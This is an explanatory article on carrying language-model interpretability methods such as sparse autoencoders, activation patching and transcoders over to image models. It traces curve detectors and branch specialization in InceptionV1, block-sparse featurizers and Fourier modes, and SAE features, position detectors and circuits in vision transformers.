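# Applying language-model interpretability methods to vision transformers and image generators

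## Background: image models, language models and the methods they share

Mechanistic interpretability uses the numbers inside a trained neural network to explain how it turns inputs into outputs. A network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes on a new list. The numbers in the new list are the activations of the layer's neurons, and the whole list is an activation vector. Engineers choose the architecture and the training data, but training sets the weights, so nobody wrote the procedure a trained classifier uses to tell cats from dogs. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) judge understanding of such a procedure by whether it lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or control or improve the network.

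Interpretability research began with image classifiers and moved to language models after progress stalled. Since 2023, researchers have been applying the methods developed on language models to image models.

### From images to text and back

In March 2020 researchers at OpenAI launched the Circuits thread, a series of articles on InceptionV1. This convolutional network has around 10,000 neurons and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) opened the series with three claims that it labelled speculative. The first is that networks represent features, or properties of the input, as directions in activation space (particular combinations of neurons, often just one neuron). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which carry out computations. The third is that similar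 features and circuits appear in different networks.

In the car circuit, for example, one neuron in a middle layer of InceptionV1 fires on cars. Its incoming weights are positive for window features in the upper part of its field of view and for wheel features in the lower part, so a person can read a crude definition of a car off the weights. Curve detectors, neurons that each respond to curved edges of one orientation, became the most thoroughly studied case.

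Many neurons could not be interpreted this way. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues generated images that maximize its activation and got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car bonnets, which have no property in common. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons make weights hard to interpret, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could represent any of 25 relations.

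The proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. Olah and colleagues saw this one layer after the car neuron, where the car feature is spread across neurons that mostly detect dogs. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can fit exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between them cause little interference as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. Superposition remains a hypothesis, though most later work assumes it is true.

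Single neurons in language models also respond to unrelated inputs. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became a popular remedy in 2023. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied one to a one-layer language model. Anthropic's summary of the work, also titled *Towards monosemanticity*, reports more than 4,000 features from a layer of 512 neurons. Around the same time, activation patching, which tests what an internal activation does by swapping it for another, became a standard tool for language models. Circuit tracing with transcoders followed in 2025.

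SAEs are older than this. *Position* (2025), a paper on what SAEs are good for, traces them to work from 2011 and 2014 that trained them directly on image pixels and recovered features such as edges. Language-model researchers instead trained SAEs on the activations inside another network. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied this method to the network where polysemantic neurons had blocked the original project. Other researchers have applied it, along with activation patching and transcoders, to image models that did not exist or had barely appeared when the Circuits thread began. Most of those models are transformers, the architecture behind language models.

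### One photograph, four kinds of model

A computer represents a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel.

A convolutional network such as InceptionV1 slides small grids of weights, for instance five by five, across the image. The weights are the same at every position, so a whisker detector works as well in the corner as in the centre. Each layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one per image position, and deeper layers combine neighbouring positions until a single vector covers most of the image. In this photograph, the polysemantic neuron described above should fire over both the cat's face and the car's front, and the size of its activation would not distinguish the two. The last layer outputs 1,000 scores, called logits, one for each ImageNet class.

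The vision transformer treats the picture as if it were a sentence. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches for the cat photograph. A learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, the patch token. The model then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's place in the sequence, and puts one extra vector in front, the CLS token, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information about the whole of it. From there all 197 vectors go through a series of identical layers. Writing $\mathbf z_\ell$ for the vectors after layer $\ell$, each layer computes

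$$\mathbf z'_\ell=\mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf z_{\ell-1}))+\mathbf z_{\ell-1},\qquad \mathbf z_\ell=\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf z'_\ell))+\mathbf z'_\ell$$

where LN rescales each vector. Attention moves information between tokens. Each of its parallel units, the attention heads, assigns every token a set of weights over all the tokens and adds in a correspondingly weighted mixture of their contents. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a two-layer network that works on each token separately, and it contains the units that people usually mean by a transformer's neurons. The "+" terms matter most for interpretability. No layer overwrites a token's vector; it only adds to it. This running sum is the residual stream, and because it is a sum, a researcher can ask how much any one head or MLP contributed. The patch token over the cat's ear begins as a record of 256 pixels and picks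 up context on the way. At the end a classifier reads the CLS token and outputs the class scores.

Every convolutional layer operates locally and treats all positions the same way. In a vision transformer, only the MLPs do this. Attention spans the whole image from the first layer, and the model has to learn from data which patches are neighbours. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that this lowers accuracy by a few percentage points relative to convolutional networks when the training set is ImageNet alone, but that vision transformers match or outperform those networks when trained on 14 to 300 million images. These differences make the two architectures useful to compare, because a feature that appears in both is unlikely to be a by-product of convolution.

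CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. An image encoder (a convolutional network or a vision transformer, depending on the version) maps a picture to a vector, and a text encoder (a transformer) maps a caption to a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the pair on 400 million images with their accompanying text from the internet. Given a batch of *N* images and *N* captions, training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the true pairs and lowers it for all the others. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, multiplied by a learned scale, the loss is

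$$\mathcal L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

CLIP is trained to match each image in a batch to its caption, and each caption to its image, with 32,768 pairs per batch. The trained model can then classify a photograph without further training by comparing the photograph's vector with those of "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and choosing the closer one. Radford and colleagues used this method to match the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard convolutional classifier, without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training examples. CLIP is also useful for interpretability because its text encoder offers a way to attach words to directions in the image representations.

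A text-to-image diffusion model runs the other way, from words to a picture. During training the model receives the cat photograph $\mathbf x_0$ mixed with random noise $\boldsymbol\epsilon$,

$$\mathbf x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,\mathbf x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\boldsymbol\epsilon,$$

where $a_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level *t* rises. From $\mathbf x_t$, the noise level and the encoded caption, the network has to predict $\boldsymbol\epsilon$. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and the prompt "a tabby cat on the bonnet of a car", removes part of the predicted noise, and repeats, typically for some tens of steps. Coarse layout tends to settle early and fine texture late. Many systems, Stable Diffusion among them, do all this on a compressed version of the image and let a separate decoder produce the pixels.

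The text encoder was often trained for another purpose. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses the text encoder from CLIP, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) notes. In earlier systems the denoiser is a U-Net, a convolutional network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid and then expands it again. Its attention layers let each image position use information from the words of the prompt. Newer systems mostly use a transformer instead. Both kinds of denoiser apply the same weights at every denoising step, so each activation has a time step as well as a layer and a position.

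### Sparse autoencoders

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, give the method in its simplest form. For an activation vector $\mathbf x$ the SAE computes

$$\mathbf c=\mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf x+\mathbf b),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=M^{\top}\mathbf c=\sum_i c_i\,\mathbf f_i$$

The rows $\mathbf f_i$ of the matrix *M* are the dictionary entries, usually several times as many as $\mathbf x$ has dimensions. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so an entry is either off or contributes a positive amount $c_i$. Training minimises

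$$\mathcal L(\mathbf x)=\|\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\|_2^2+\alpha\|\mathbf c\|_1$$

Minimizing the squared error favors an accurate copy, and minimizing the other term, the sum of the coefficients times a constant $\alpha$, favors using few entries. Cunningham and colleagues keep every $\mathbf f_i$ at length 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors, without using fewer entries.

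A toy case with three neurons makes the trade visible. Suppose the dictionary contains a cat-face entry (0.8, 0.6, 0), a car-front entry (0.8, 0, 0.6) and several more. The cat photograph produces the activation (2.4, 1.2, 0.6). Neuron 1 reads 2.4, which mixes cat and car. The SAE can write the vector as 2 × cat face + 1 × car front, which reproduces it exactly:

$$2\,(0.8,\,0.6,\,0)+1\,(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)=(2.4,\,1.2,\,0.6)$$

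With $\alpha=0.1$ the loss is 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.30. A dictionary whose entries were the three neurons would also copy the vector without error, but its coefficients would add up to 4.2, giving a loss of 0.42. Training therefore favours the cat and car entries. The number of SAE features active on one token is called L0, which is 2 here. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, typical values range from 12 to 74. Later variants use separate matrices for encoding and decoding, and some replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the *K* largest coefficients (Top-K).

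The loss does not measure interpretability, so whether the features are interpretable has to be tested. Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples, then predict its activations on new text using only that description. They scored each feature by the correlation between its predicted and actual activations. On average, SAE features scored higher than single neurons and other decompositions, but their scores varied. Among the first five features of one dictionary, one for the letter W scored 0.55, and one that the describing model interpreted as marking actions by a subject or object scored −0.11. The advantage of SAE features also shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

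### Activation patching

An SAE feature may describe information that is present in a layer but that the rest of the network doesn't use. Activation patching tests whether the network uses an internal activation by copying it from one run of the model into another and checking whether the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes three runs, which apply to the cat photograph as follows.

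The clean run uses the original picture. As a score, take the logit for "tabby cat" minus the logit for some breed of dog, and say it comes to 4. The corrupted run uses the same picture with noise over the cat, and the score drops to 0. The third run feeds in the corrupted picture again but overwrites the output of a single attention head with the value saved from the clean run. If the score is now 3, the head's recovery is

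$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{3-0}{4-0}=75\%$$

Repeating this for every head, layer and position produces a map of where the relevant information is. The procedure is also called causal tracing when, as here, the input is corrupted and single components are restored from the clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that a late component's activation in the clean run already reflects clean input from everything before it, so restoring it can also restore the effects of many earlier components. A recovery of 75% therefore does not necessarily mean that the head itself contributed three quarters of the effect. They also warn that the direction of the copy matters, because restoring an activation tests whether it is sufficient, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary. If the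 score depends on an ear feature and a whisker feature together, restoring either one alone in the corrupted run achieves nothing, while corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the score. If one of the two is enough, restoring either one recovers the score, while corrupting only one has no effect.

The choice of corruption can also change the result. Zhang and Nanda compared random noise with swapping in a similar phrase ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower") on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 Small. Noise gave a clear peak around layer 16. With swaps, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states that never occur in normal use, offer tentative evidence for this, and recommend swaps. Swaps are harder to make in photographs, where putting a dog on the car bonnet without changing any other pixels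 takes careful editing.

### Transcoders and circuit tracing

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation vector, so its features describe the network's state at one point. A transcoder instead predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. Its features therefore approximate the layer's computation and can be linked to features in other layers.

Circuit analysis needs to link features across an MLP, which is hard to do with SAEs. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so tracing it through an MLP yields a circuit that is either unmanageably large or fails to separate the parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer language model with transcoders whose features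 can write to every later layer. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output. The model with replaced MLPs agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about half of a varied set of prompts. Because this is a fair but inexact approximation, they checked the graphs by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects, which mostly agreed. Their method also holds the attention pattern fixed, so it shows what information passed between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. This is a sizeable gap for vision transformers, where only attention relates one part of the picture to another.

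### What changes when text gives way to images

The mathematics of these methods does not depend on words. An SAE accepts any vector, whether it comes from a patch token or a word. But some steps require a person to interpret something, and Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prisma* that language tools do not simply carry over to those steps.

Text is made up of tokens from a fixed list, which has 49,152 entries in CLIP's text encoder, and a researcher can count the tokens that activate a feature. Image patches have no such list because pixels vary continuously. Researchers usually look instead at the images that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they share. This requires more interpretation, since a feature that activates on a photograph of a cat might represent fur, stripes, or one thing sitting on another.

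Image models have no output vocabulary either. In a language model, the logit lens multiplies a vector from a middle layer by the final output matrix to show which words the vector makes most likely. An ImageNet classifier has only 1,000 class names to use in this way, and CLIP's image encoder has none, only an output vector to compare with captions. Another way to decode a vector is to give it to a diffusion model and look at the image it generates.

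Patching experiments on language models often use prompts of a handful of words, with the subject at a known position. The cat photograph makes 196 patches, or 49 if the squares are 32 pixels wide, and the cat may cover dozens of them, so restoring a single patch token will often do little. Tokens in a language model also can't attend to later tokens, whereas every patch in a vision transformer can attend to every other from the first layer. The CLS token's activations have different statistics from those of the patches, so a dictionary that suits one may not suit the other.

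Training objectives differ as well. Language models learn to predict the next token, so a patching experiment can be scored by comparing the logit of the right token with that of a wrong one. Image models learn to name a class, to match images with captions, to remove noise or, in the case of Meta's DINO models, to give matching outputs for different views of one picture without any labels. A classifier's logits can be compared in the same way as a language model's. An image generator has no single correct picture for a prompt such as "a tabby cat on the bonnet of a car", so the experimenter needs an external way to score the output. This is often CLIP, in which case the result depends partly on what CLIP can recognise.

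## InceptionV1 reopened with sparse autoencoders

Between 2020 and 2026, researchers described InceptionV1's curve detectors as single neurons, as SAE features, and as blocks, which are small groups of directions. They all studied the same trained network, so any differences in their findings come from the method. Searching for curve detectors in a vision transformer changes the network as well, so a different finding there could come from either the network or the method.

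### Curve detectors as neurons

The first five layers of InceptionV1, which researchers call early vision, have 1,056 neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, sorted them by hand into families whose members detect the same pattern in different orientations or colours. They described the families as ad hoc. Many neurons in mixed3b, the last of the five layers, fitted no family. Some seemed to be an early step in detecting an animal's body part but also responded to many other things.

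In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues examined one of these families, the ten curve detectors of mixed3b. They claimed that curves cause these neurons to fire, largely regardless of radius, colour or texture, that the neurons have no meaningful second function, and that together the ten cover all orientations.

The claim about second functions was the hardest to establish. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to them. The strongest responses came from curves near the neuron's preferred orientation, but the neuron fires in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. When the researchers weighted images by activation, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's total output. They attributed the rest to noisy images and labelling errors, and visualizations of what had driven the neuron did reveal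 faint curves that Cammarata had missed. Still, the cause of almost half the output remains open to dispute.

Photographs don't come with labels for orientation and radius, so the researchers also drew their own curves and varied both. Some of these drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images. The researchers plotted the results for a whole family as radial tuning curves, where the direction from the centre is the orientation of the drawn curve and the distance from the centre is the neuron's activation, so each neuron appears as a petal.

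The ten petals left two large gaps at the top of the circle and smaller ones at the bottom. The researchers suggested that this was partly because mixed3b also contains "double curve" neurons, which respond to two different orientations and help fill the gaps. Curve detectors in the two preceding layers had a weak second petal 180 degrees from the main one, which the researchers called an echo. The mixed3b neurons had no echoes.

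From mixed3a onwards, InceptionV1's layers consist of four parallel branches with filters of different sizes, and the branches share no information until the layer ends. *Branch Specialization* (Voss, Goh and colleagues, 2021) found that the branch of mixed3b with five-by-five filters has only 96 of the layer's 480 neurons but contains all 30 of the layer's curve-related neurons, including those for circles, spirals and double curves. The probability of this happening by chance is less than 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>.

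Voss and colleagues suspect a feedback loop during training. If the early part of a branch happens to compute some ingredients of curves, the later part can build curve detectors from them, which makes the ingredients more useful. Large filters may instead simply suit curves, but they point out that the five-by-five branch of the neighbouring layer, mixed3a, specializes in colour. That branch contains all nine of the layer's detectors for black and white versus colour, although it has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons.

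### Sparse autoencoders fill the gaps

Gorton trained SAEs on the same five layers in 2024. The PyTorch copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a visualization library, had a normalization layer that differed slightly from the original, and this difference changed the network's behaviour significantly. Gorton corrected the layer so that the network matched the one in the Circuits articles.

For training data, Gorton sampled ten positions from each ImageNet image in proportion to the size of their activations, because most positions show background and produce small activations. Training covered 5 billion activation vectors, or about 500 passes through the stored data. The dictionaries had twice as many entries as neurons in the first layer, four times as many in the next two, and eight times as many in mixed3a and mixed3b. To save computation, Gorton used only the three-by-three branch of mixed3a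 and the five-by-five branch of mixed3b, assuming that each feature would sit in the branch whose filter size suited it best.

Some neurons that had been hard to describe split into recognizable features. The 2020 taxonomy had no category for neuron 44 of conv2d1, the second layer. The SAE splits it into detectors for brightness gradients in various orientations, for colour contrast and for edges. Neuron 376 of mixed3b, which responds to object boundaries and more strongly to those with fur on one side, splits into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Gorton checked such features on images from ten evenly spaced levels of activation, because a feature's strongest examples can look consistent even when its weaker ones don't.

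Gorton repeated the drawn-curve experiment with SAE features. Some closely matched the known curve neurons. Others peaked at orientations where no neuron did, filling several of the gaps in the radial plot. These results support the 2020 claim that InceptionV1 detects curves and strengthen the claim that its family of curve detectors spans all orientations. They also show that the ten known neurons are not the whole family.

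Double-curve neurons looked like a natural case of superposition, with two curve features sharing one neuron. Gorton tested this on neuron 359 of mixed3b. The SAE mostly decomposed it into three features. Two were a left curve and a right curve, but the third was another double curve. Gorton suspected that this third feature was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a higher sparsity penalty. As the penalty rose, the double-curve feature's maximum activation fell and the maximum activations of the two single-curve features rose.

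This trend supports superposition, but it comes from three SAEs and one neuron. The answer also depends on the penalty used in training, and a higher penalty can split things that belong together as well as things that don't. Gorton called the study a very early report and gave examples without measuring how common such splits are. The evidence also covers only what activates the features, because Gorton did not change them to see whether later layers use them.

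### Features that cross branches

In an appendix, Gorton later tested the assumption behind the single-branch SAEs and found it wrong. Gorton trained an SAE on all of mixed3b and measured how much of each feature's positive weight falls on neurons in the five-by-five branch. No feature had more than about 80% of its positive weight there, some had almost none, and many were spread across branches. The published features remain valid, but an SAE trained on one branch misses features that span several.

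The features most concentrated in the five-by-five branch, which has a fifth of the layer's neurons, were disproportionately curve detectors. Voss and colleagues were therefore right that curves favour this branch, but their count of 30 out of 30 was for neurons, and the separation is less clean for features. An early experiment on mixed5b, a much later layer, found only a small fraction of features concentrated in the five-by-five branch.

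Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the study of branch specialization to the five layers from mixed4a to mixed4e. Bozoukov trained each SAE on a whole layer, with about a billion activation vectors, a dictionary 16 times the layer's width and 32 active features at a time. In mixed4a, the five-by-five branch specialises in complex shapes, as Voss and colleagues had proposed. In the later layers it specialises in animals: mostly poses and positions in mixed4b, a mixture of poses and general animal features in mixed4c, and particular species in mixed4d and mixed4e. Colour features in mixed4d tend to be in a branch with one-by-one filters.

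Bozoukov also traced a path through three layers. Features for animals facing left and right in mixed4b feed a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs in mixed4d. Each draws more on the five-by-five branch than on any other.

Specialization is weaker in mixed4d than in mixed3b. Animal features typically have 40–60% of their weight on the five-by-five branch. Bozoukov counts even a feature with about 40% as specialized, but doesn't say what share a feature spread evenly over the layer would have, so it is hard to say how far 40% exceeds chance. The study also presents selected examples, not a full taxonomy.

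### Why an SAE divides a circle

Gorton found new curve detectors, but it is unclear how many exist. Orientation is continuous, so a larger dictionary could always fit another between two existing ones.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, isolated the problem by training SAEs on points from a circle, a simple example of a manifold (a smooth shape on which a point can move continuously). Suppose the dictionary has four entries of length 1, pointing right, up, left and down. The SAE then reconstructs a point at 45 degrees on the unit circle with coefficients of 0.71 on "right" and 0.71 on "up", and the sparsity penalty applies to their sum, 1.41. A fifth entry pointing at 45 degrees would reproduce the same point with a single coefficient of 1. Each additional entry reduces the penalty a little more, so training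 can lower the loss by covering the circle with ever narrower features. Michaud and colleagues call this tiling, and warn that it may use up dictionary entries needed for rarer features.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of tiling: shattering, in which the features divide a manifold into nearly separate pieces, and dilution, in which many features overlap and no small group of them accounts for the whole manifold. In both cases the SAE's output does not show which features belong together, so a researcher has to work that out afterwards.

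Gorton had already tried to find such groups during training. In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024), Gorton recorded mixed3b's activations for each image in 16 rotations and their mirror images, then trained a sparse network to reconstruct the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original. Each of the network's features therefore includes a record of how it changes as the image rotates. Curve features repeat only after 360 degrees, while line features repeat after 180 because a line turned halfway round looks the same. The features also clustered into most of the families identified by eye in the 2020 taxonomy, and did so more distinctly than ordinary SAE features. This supports the hand-made families, but the method still represents each family as a collection of separate features.

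### Block-sparse featurizers

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, changed the unit instead. Their block-sparse featurizer assumes that an activation vector is a sum of a few points, each from a different low-dimensional region. An SAE gives each dictionary entry one direction and one coefficient. A block-sparse featurizer gives each entry *b* directions, which form the rows of a matrix $D_g$, and *b* coefficients, which form a short vector $\mathbf z_g$. In the simplest version,

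$$\mathbf u=\mathbf xW+\mathbf c,\qquad \mathbf z_g=\begin{cases}\mathbf u_g & \text{if } \|\mathbf u_g\|_2 \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest block norms}\\ \mathbf 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=\sum_g \mathbf z_g D_g$$

where *W* and $\mathbf c$ are learned and $\mathbf u_g$ is the part of $\mathbf u$ that belongs to block *g*. Training minimizes only the reconstruction error, because the rule that keeps *k* blocks already ensures sparsity.

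Three blocks of two coefficients each, with values (3, −4), (2, 2) and (0, 1), have norms of 5, 2.8 and 1. With *k* = 1, the featurizer keeps (3, −4) whole and sets the other two to zero. The norm of 5 measures how strongly the concept is present, and the direction of (3, −4) indicates which version of it. Using both coefficients of an active block doesn't count further toward *k*, so there is no longer a reason to divide a circle into narrow features. The coefficients also need to be able to go negative, because a ReLU would remove the −4 and confine each block to one quadrant, where a full circle doesn't fit.

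Fel and colleagues first tried block-sparse featurizers on artificial data made by adding up points from circles, spheres and other known shapes. Their three versions recovered between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape in a single block, against about 53% for a Top-K SAE. These data follow the method's assumption exactly, so the test shows that the method works if the assumption holds, but not whether real networks satisfy it. They also applied the method to the vision transformer DINOv3 and the image generator SDXL, but InceptionV1 has well-documented neurons and SAE features to compare against.

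The version used for InceptionV1 has perpendicular directions within each block and uses the same matrix for encoding and decoding. Each block has 16 dimensions, far more than a circle needs. In a repeat of the drawn-curve experiment, one block stayed active at every orientation, whereas individual neurons and SAE features had each covered a narrow range of orientations.

As the drawn curve turns through 360 degrees, the block's contribution to the reconstruction traces a loop in its 16-dimensional space. On this view, the neurons' gaps are stretches of the loop where no single neuron peaks, and Gorton's additional SAE detectors divide the loop further. Drawn curves cannot show whether the block also responds to other things in photographs, which Cammarata had tested for neuron 379 by hand labelling.

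### What the Fourier modes mean

The loop need not be a plain circle. If $\theta$ is the orientation of the drawn curve, any smooth closed loop can be written as

$$\mathbf m(\theta)=\mathbf m_0+\sum_{\omega=1,2,3,\dots}\left(\mathbf a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+\mathbf b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\right)$$

where $\mathbf a_\omega$ and $\mathbf b_\omega$ are fixed vectors. Each term in the sum is a Fourier mode of orientation, and it goes round $\omega$ times while the curve turns once. Mode 1 takes a different value for every orientation. Mode 2 has the same value for a curve and the same curve upside down, so it tracks the tilt of the curve but not which way it opens. Mode 3 repeats every 120 degrees. A mode's share of the variance is $\|\mathbf a_\omega\|^2+\|\mathbf b_\omega\|^2$ divided by the total over all modes. For the curve block, Fel and colleagues measured 59% for mode 1, 18% for mode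 2 and 12% for mode 3.

A few modes added together can produce a petal. The sum cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ equals 3 at 0 degrees, falls to 0 at 45 degrees and stays below 0.1 until it climbs back towards the peak. After a ReLU, it looks like a curve detector for one orientation. Replacing θ with θ − 30° gives a detector for an orientation 30 degrees away. A neuron or an SAE feature can therefore produce a single petal by measuring the loop along one direction, and its neighbour can produce another by measuring along a different direction. In this sense, both are slices of one continuous object.

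The modes may also explain why earlier work found responses that repeat every 180 degrees in some families of neurons. Fel and colleagues attribute these responses to mode 2. A neuron that weights mode 2 heavily will respond to both a curve and its upside-down version. The echoes in *Curve Detectors* have this form, though they appeared in the layers before mixed3b and not in the ten mixed3b neurons.

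With enough modes, a Fourier series can describe any loop, including one distorted by noise. Fel and colleagues therefore passed artificial inputs through the same block. An input with only mode 1 produced only mode 1. When they added noise equal in size to everything outside mode 1, modes 2 and 3 each received about 0.04% of the variance, hundreds of times less than in the real response. The network's raw response to curves, before any featurizer, has an even larger share of its variance in these modes. This is good evidence that modes 2 and 3 come from InceptionV1 rather than from noise or the block.

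Narrow tuning alone could account for most of the higher modes that Fel and colleagues measured in InceptionV1, so these modes may not be further properties of curves that the network has learned. Cammarata and colleagues had described each neuron's tuning as a bell-shaped bump around its preferred orientation, and a narrow bump always contains higher modes. If a ring of neurons had identical bell-shaped tuning curves with a standard deviation of 20 degrees, spaced evenly around the circle, their joint response would have 43, 30, 16 and 7% of its variance in modes 1 to 4. The raw response measured in InceptionV1 has 44, 26, 17 and 7%. If narrow tuning is the explanation, a ring of tuned neurons and a loop with several modes are two descriptions of the same activations.

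## Curve detectors and circuits in a vision transformer

In 2020, when nearly all image models were convolutional, *Zoom In* conjectured that different networks learn similar features and circuits. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three vision transformers: a classifier trained on ImageNet's labels ("the ViT" from here on), CLIP's image encoder, and DINOv2, a Meta model trained without labels. All three contain curve detectors that draw on simpler line detectors, as those in InceptionV1 do. The evidence that transformers share features with convolutional networks is considerably stronger than the evidence that they build them in the same way.

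### Features at every layer

Kim and colleagues trained a separate Top-K SAE on the residual stream at each layer, using every token of ImageNet's training images, including the CLS token. They tried a range of dictionary sizes and values of *K*, and kept SAEs that explained more than 85% of the activations' variance. Deeper layers generally needed larger dictionaries or more active features to reach that threshold.

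The researchers then labelled 200 features by hand at each of eleven layers (numbered 0 to 10) in each model, 6,600 features in total. Early-layer features often fire on a single patch out of hundreds, so Kim and colleagues displayed the patches that activate each feature most as well as the whole images. This revealed consistent patterns in many early features that had looked meaningless. As in InceptionV1, simple properties such as colour dominate the early layers, and objects become common in the late ones.

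To compare SAE features with neurons, the researchers rated 640 visualizations per layer, drawn from a mixture of both. They scored each one as interpretable (1), maybe (0.5) or not (0), without knowing whether it showed a feature or a neuron. People who work on interpretability may see patterns too readily, so 16 students with no background in the field also gave ratings, for about two hours each. Both groups rated features as more interpretable than neurons at every layer. Scores were lower in the middle layers, where some features responded to the gap between two objects or to vanishing points. These ratings cover only a feature's strongest examples, whereas Gorton had also checked weaker ones in InceptionV1.

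### Curves, corners and positions

Kim and colleagues repeated the radial tuning experiment from *Curve Detectors*. They drew images with a small curve in every patch, varied the angle and curvature, and recorded each feature's highest activation at each angle. Each curve detector in an early layer of the ViT responded to a particular angle, and together the detectors covered the full circle, whereas InceptionV1's ten curve neurons had left gaps.

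Taking the highest activation over all curvatures doesn't show whether a detector responds to only some of them. The full coverage of orientations may also result partly from the SAE's tendency to split a continuous property into many features that each cover part of its range. A single block might cover every orientation in the vision transformer too, as Fel and colleagues found in InceptionV1.

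The drawn curves also fitted inside single patches, so the experiment doesn't show whether the curve detectors still respond when a curve crosses patch boundaries. At least one early feature fails in this case. Feature 5 of layer 0 detects L-shaped corners when they are well aligned with the patch grid, but doesn't respond when a corner straddles several patches. Shifting a photograph by eight pixels mostly just moves the response in a convolutional network, but in a ViT with 16-pixel patches it can split a corner between patches and stop the feature from responding.

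The transformers also have position detectors, which fire at particular places regardless of what the picture shows. Kim and colleagues found them with a measure developed for language models. If a feature fires with frequency $p_i$ at position *i* and with frequency *p* overall, its mutual information with position, over *T* positions, is

$$I=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\left[p_i\log\frac{p_i}{p}+(1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-p}\right]$$

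A feature that fires equally often everywhere scores 0. One that fires on every patch in the top row of a 14 × 14 grid and nowhere else scores 0.26 with natural logarithms. Kim and colleagues set the threshold at 0.05. The position detectors they found in early layers mark particular rows, columns or patches, while those in deeper layers mark more diffuse regions. Together they cover the whole grid. The researchers attribute these detectors to position embeddings, which InceptionV1 lacks.

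### From features to circuits

The residual replacement model represents a transformer as a graph. Each node is either an SAE feature in one layer's residual stream or an error term, which stands for whatever that layer's SAE failed to reconstruct. Edges connect nodes in adjacent layers. The importance of an edge from an upstream feature *u* to a downstream feature *d* is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\cdot\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\cdot(u-u')$$

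where *m* is the logit of the target class minus the average logit over all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of *u* across the dataset.

Suppose a "green" feature has an activation of 3 on a photograph and a median activation of 0. Each unit of "green" raises an "apple" feature by 0.5, and each unit of "apple" raises the class score by 2. The edge from "green" to "apple" has an importance of 2 × 0.5 × (3 − 0) = 3. This approximates how much the class score would fall in an activation patching experiment that resets "green" to its median and lets only "apple" pass on the change. The approximation, called attribution patching, uses gradients to avoid running the model separately for every feature.

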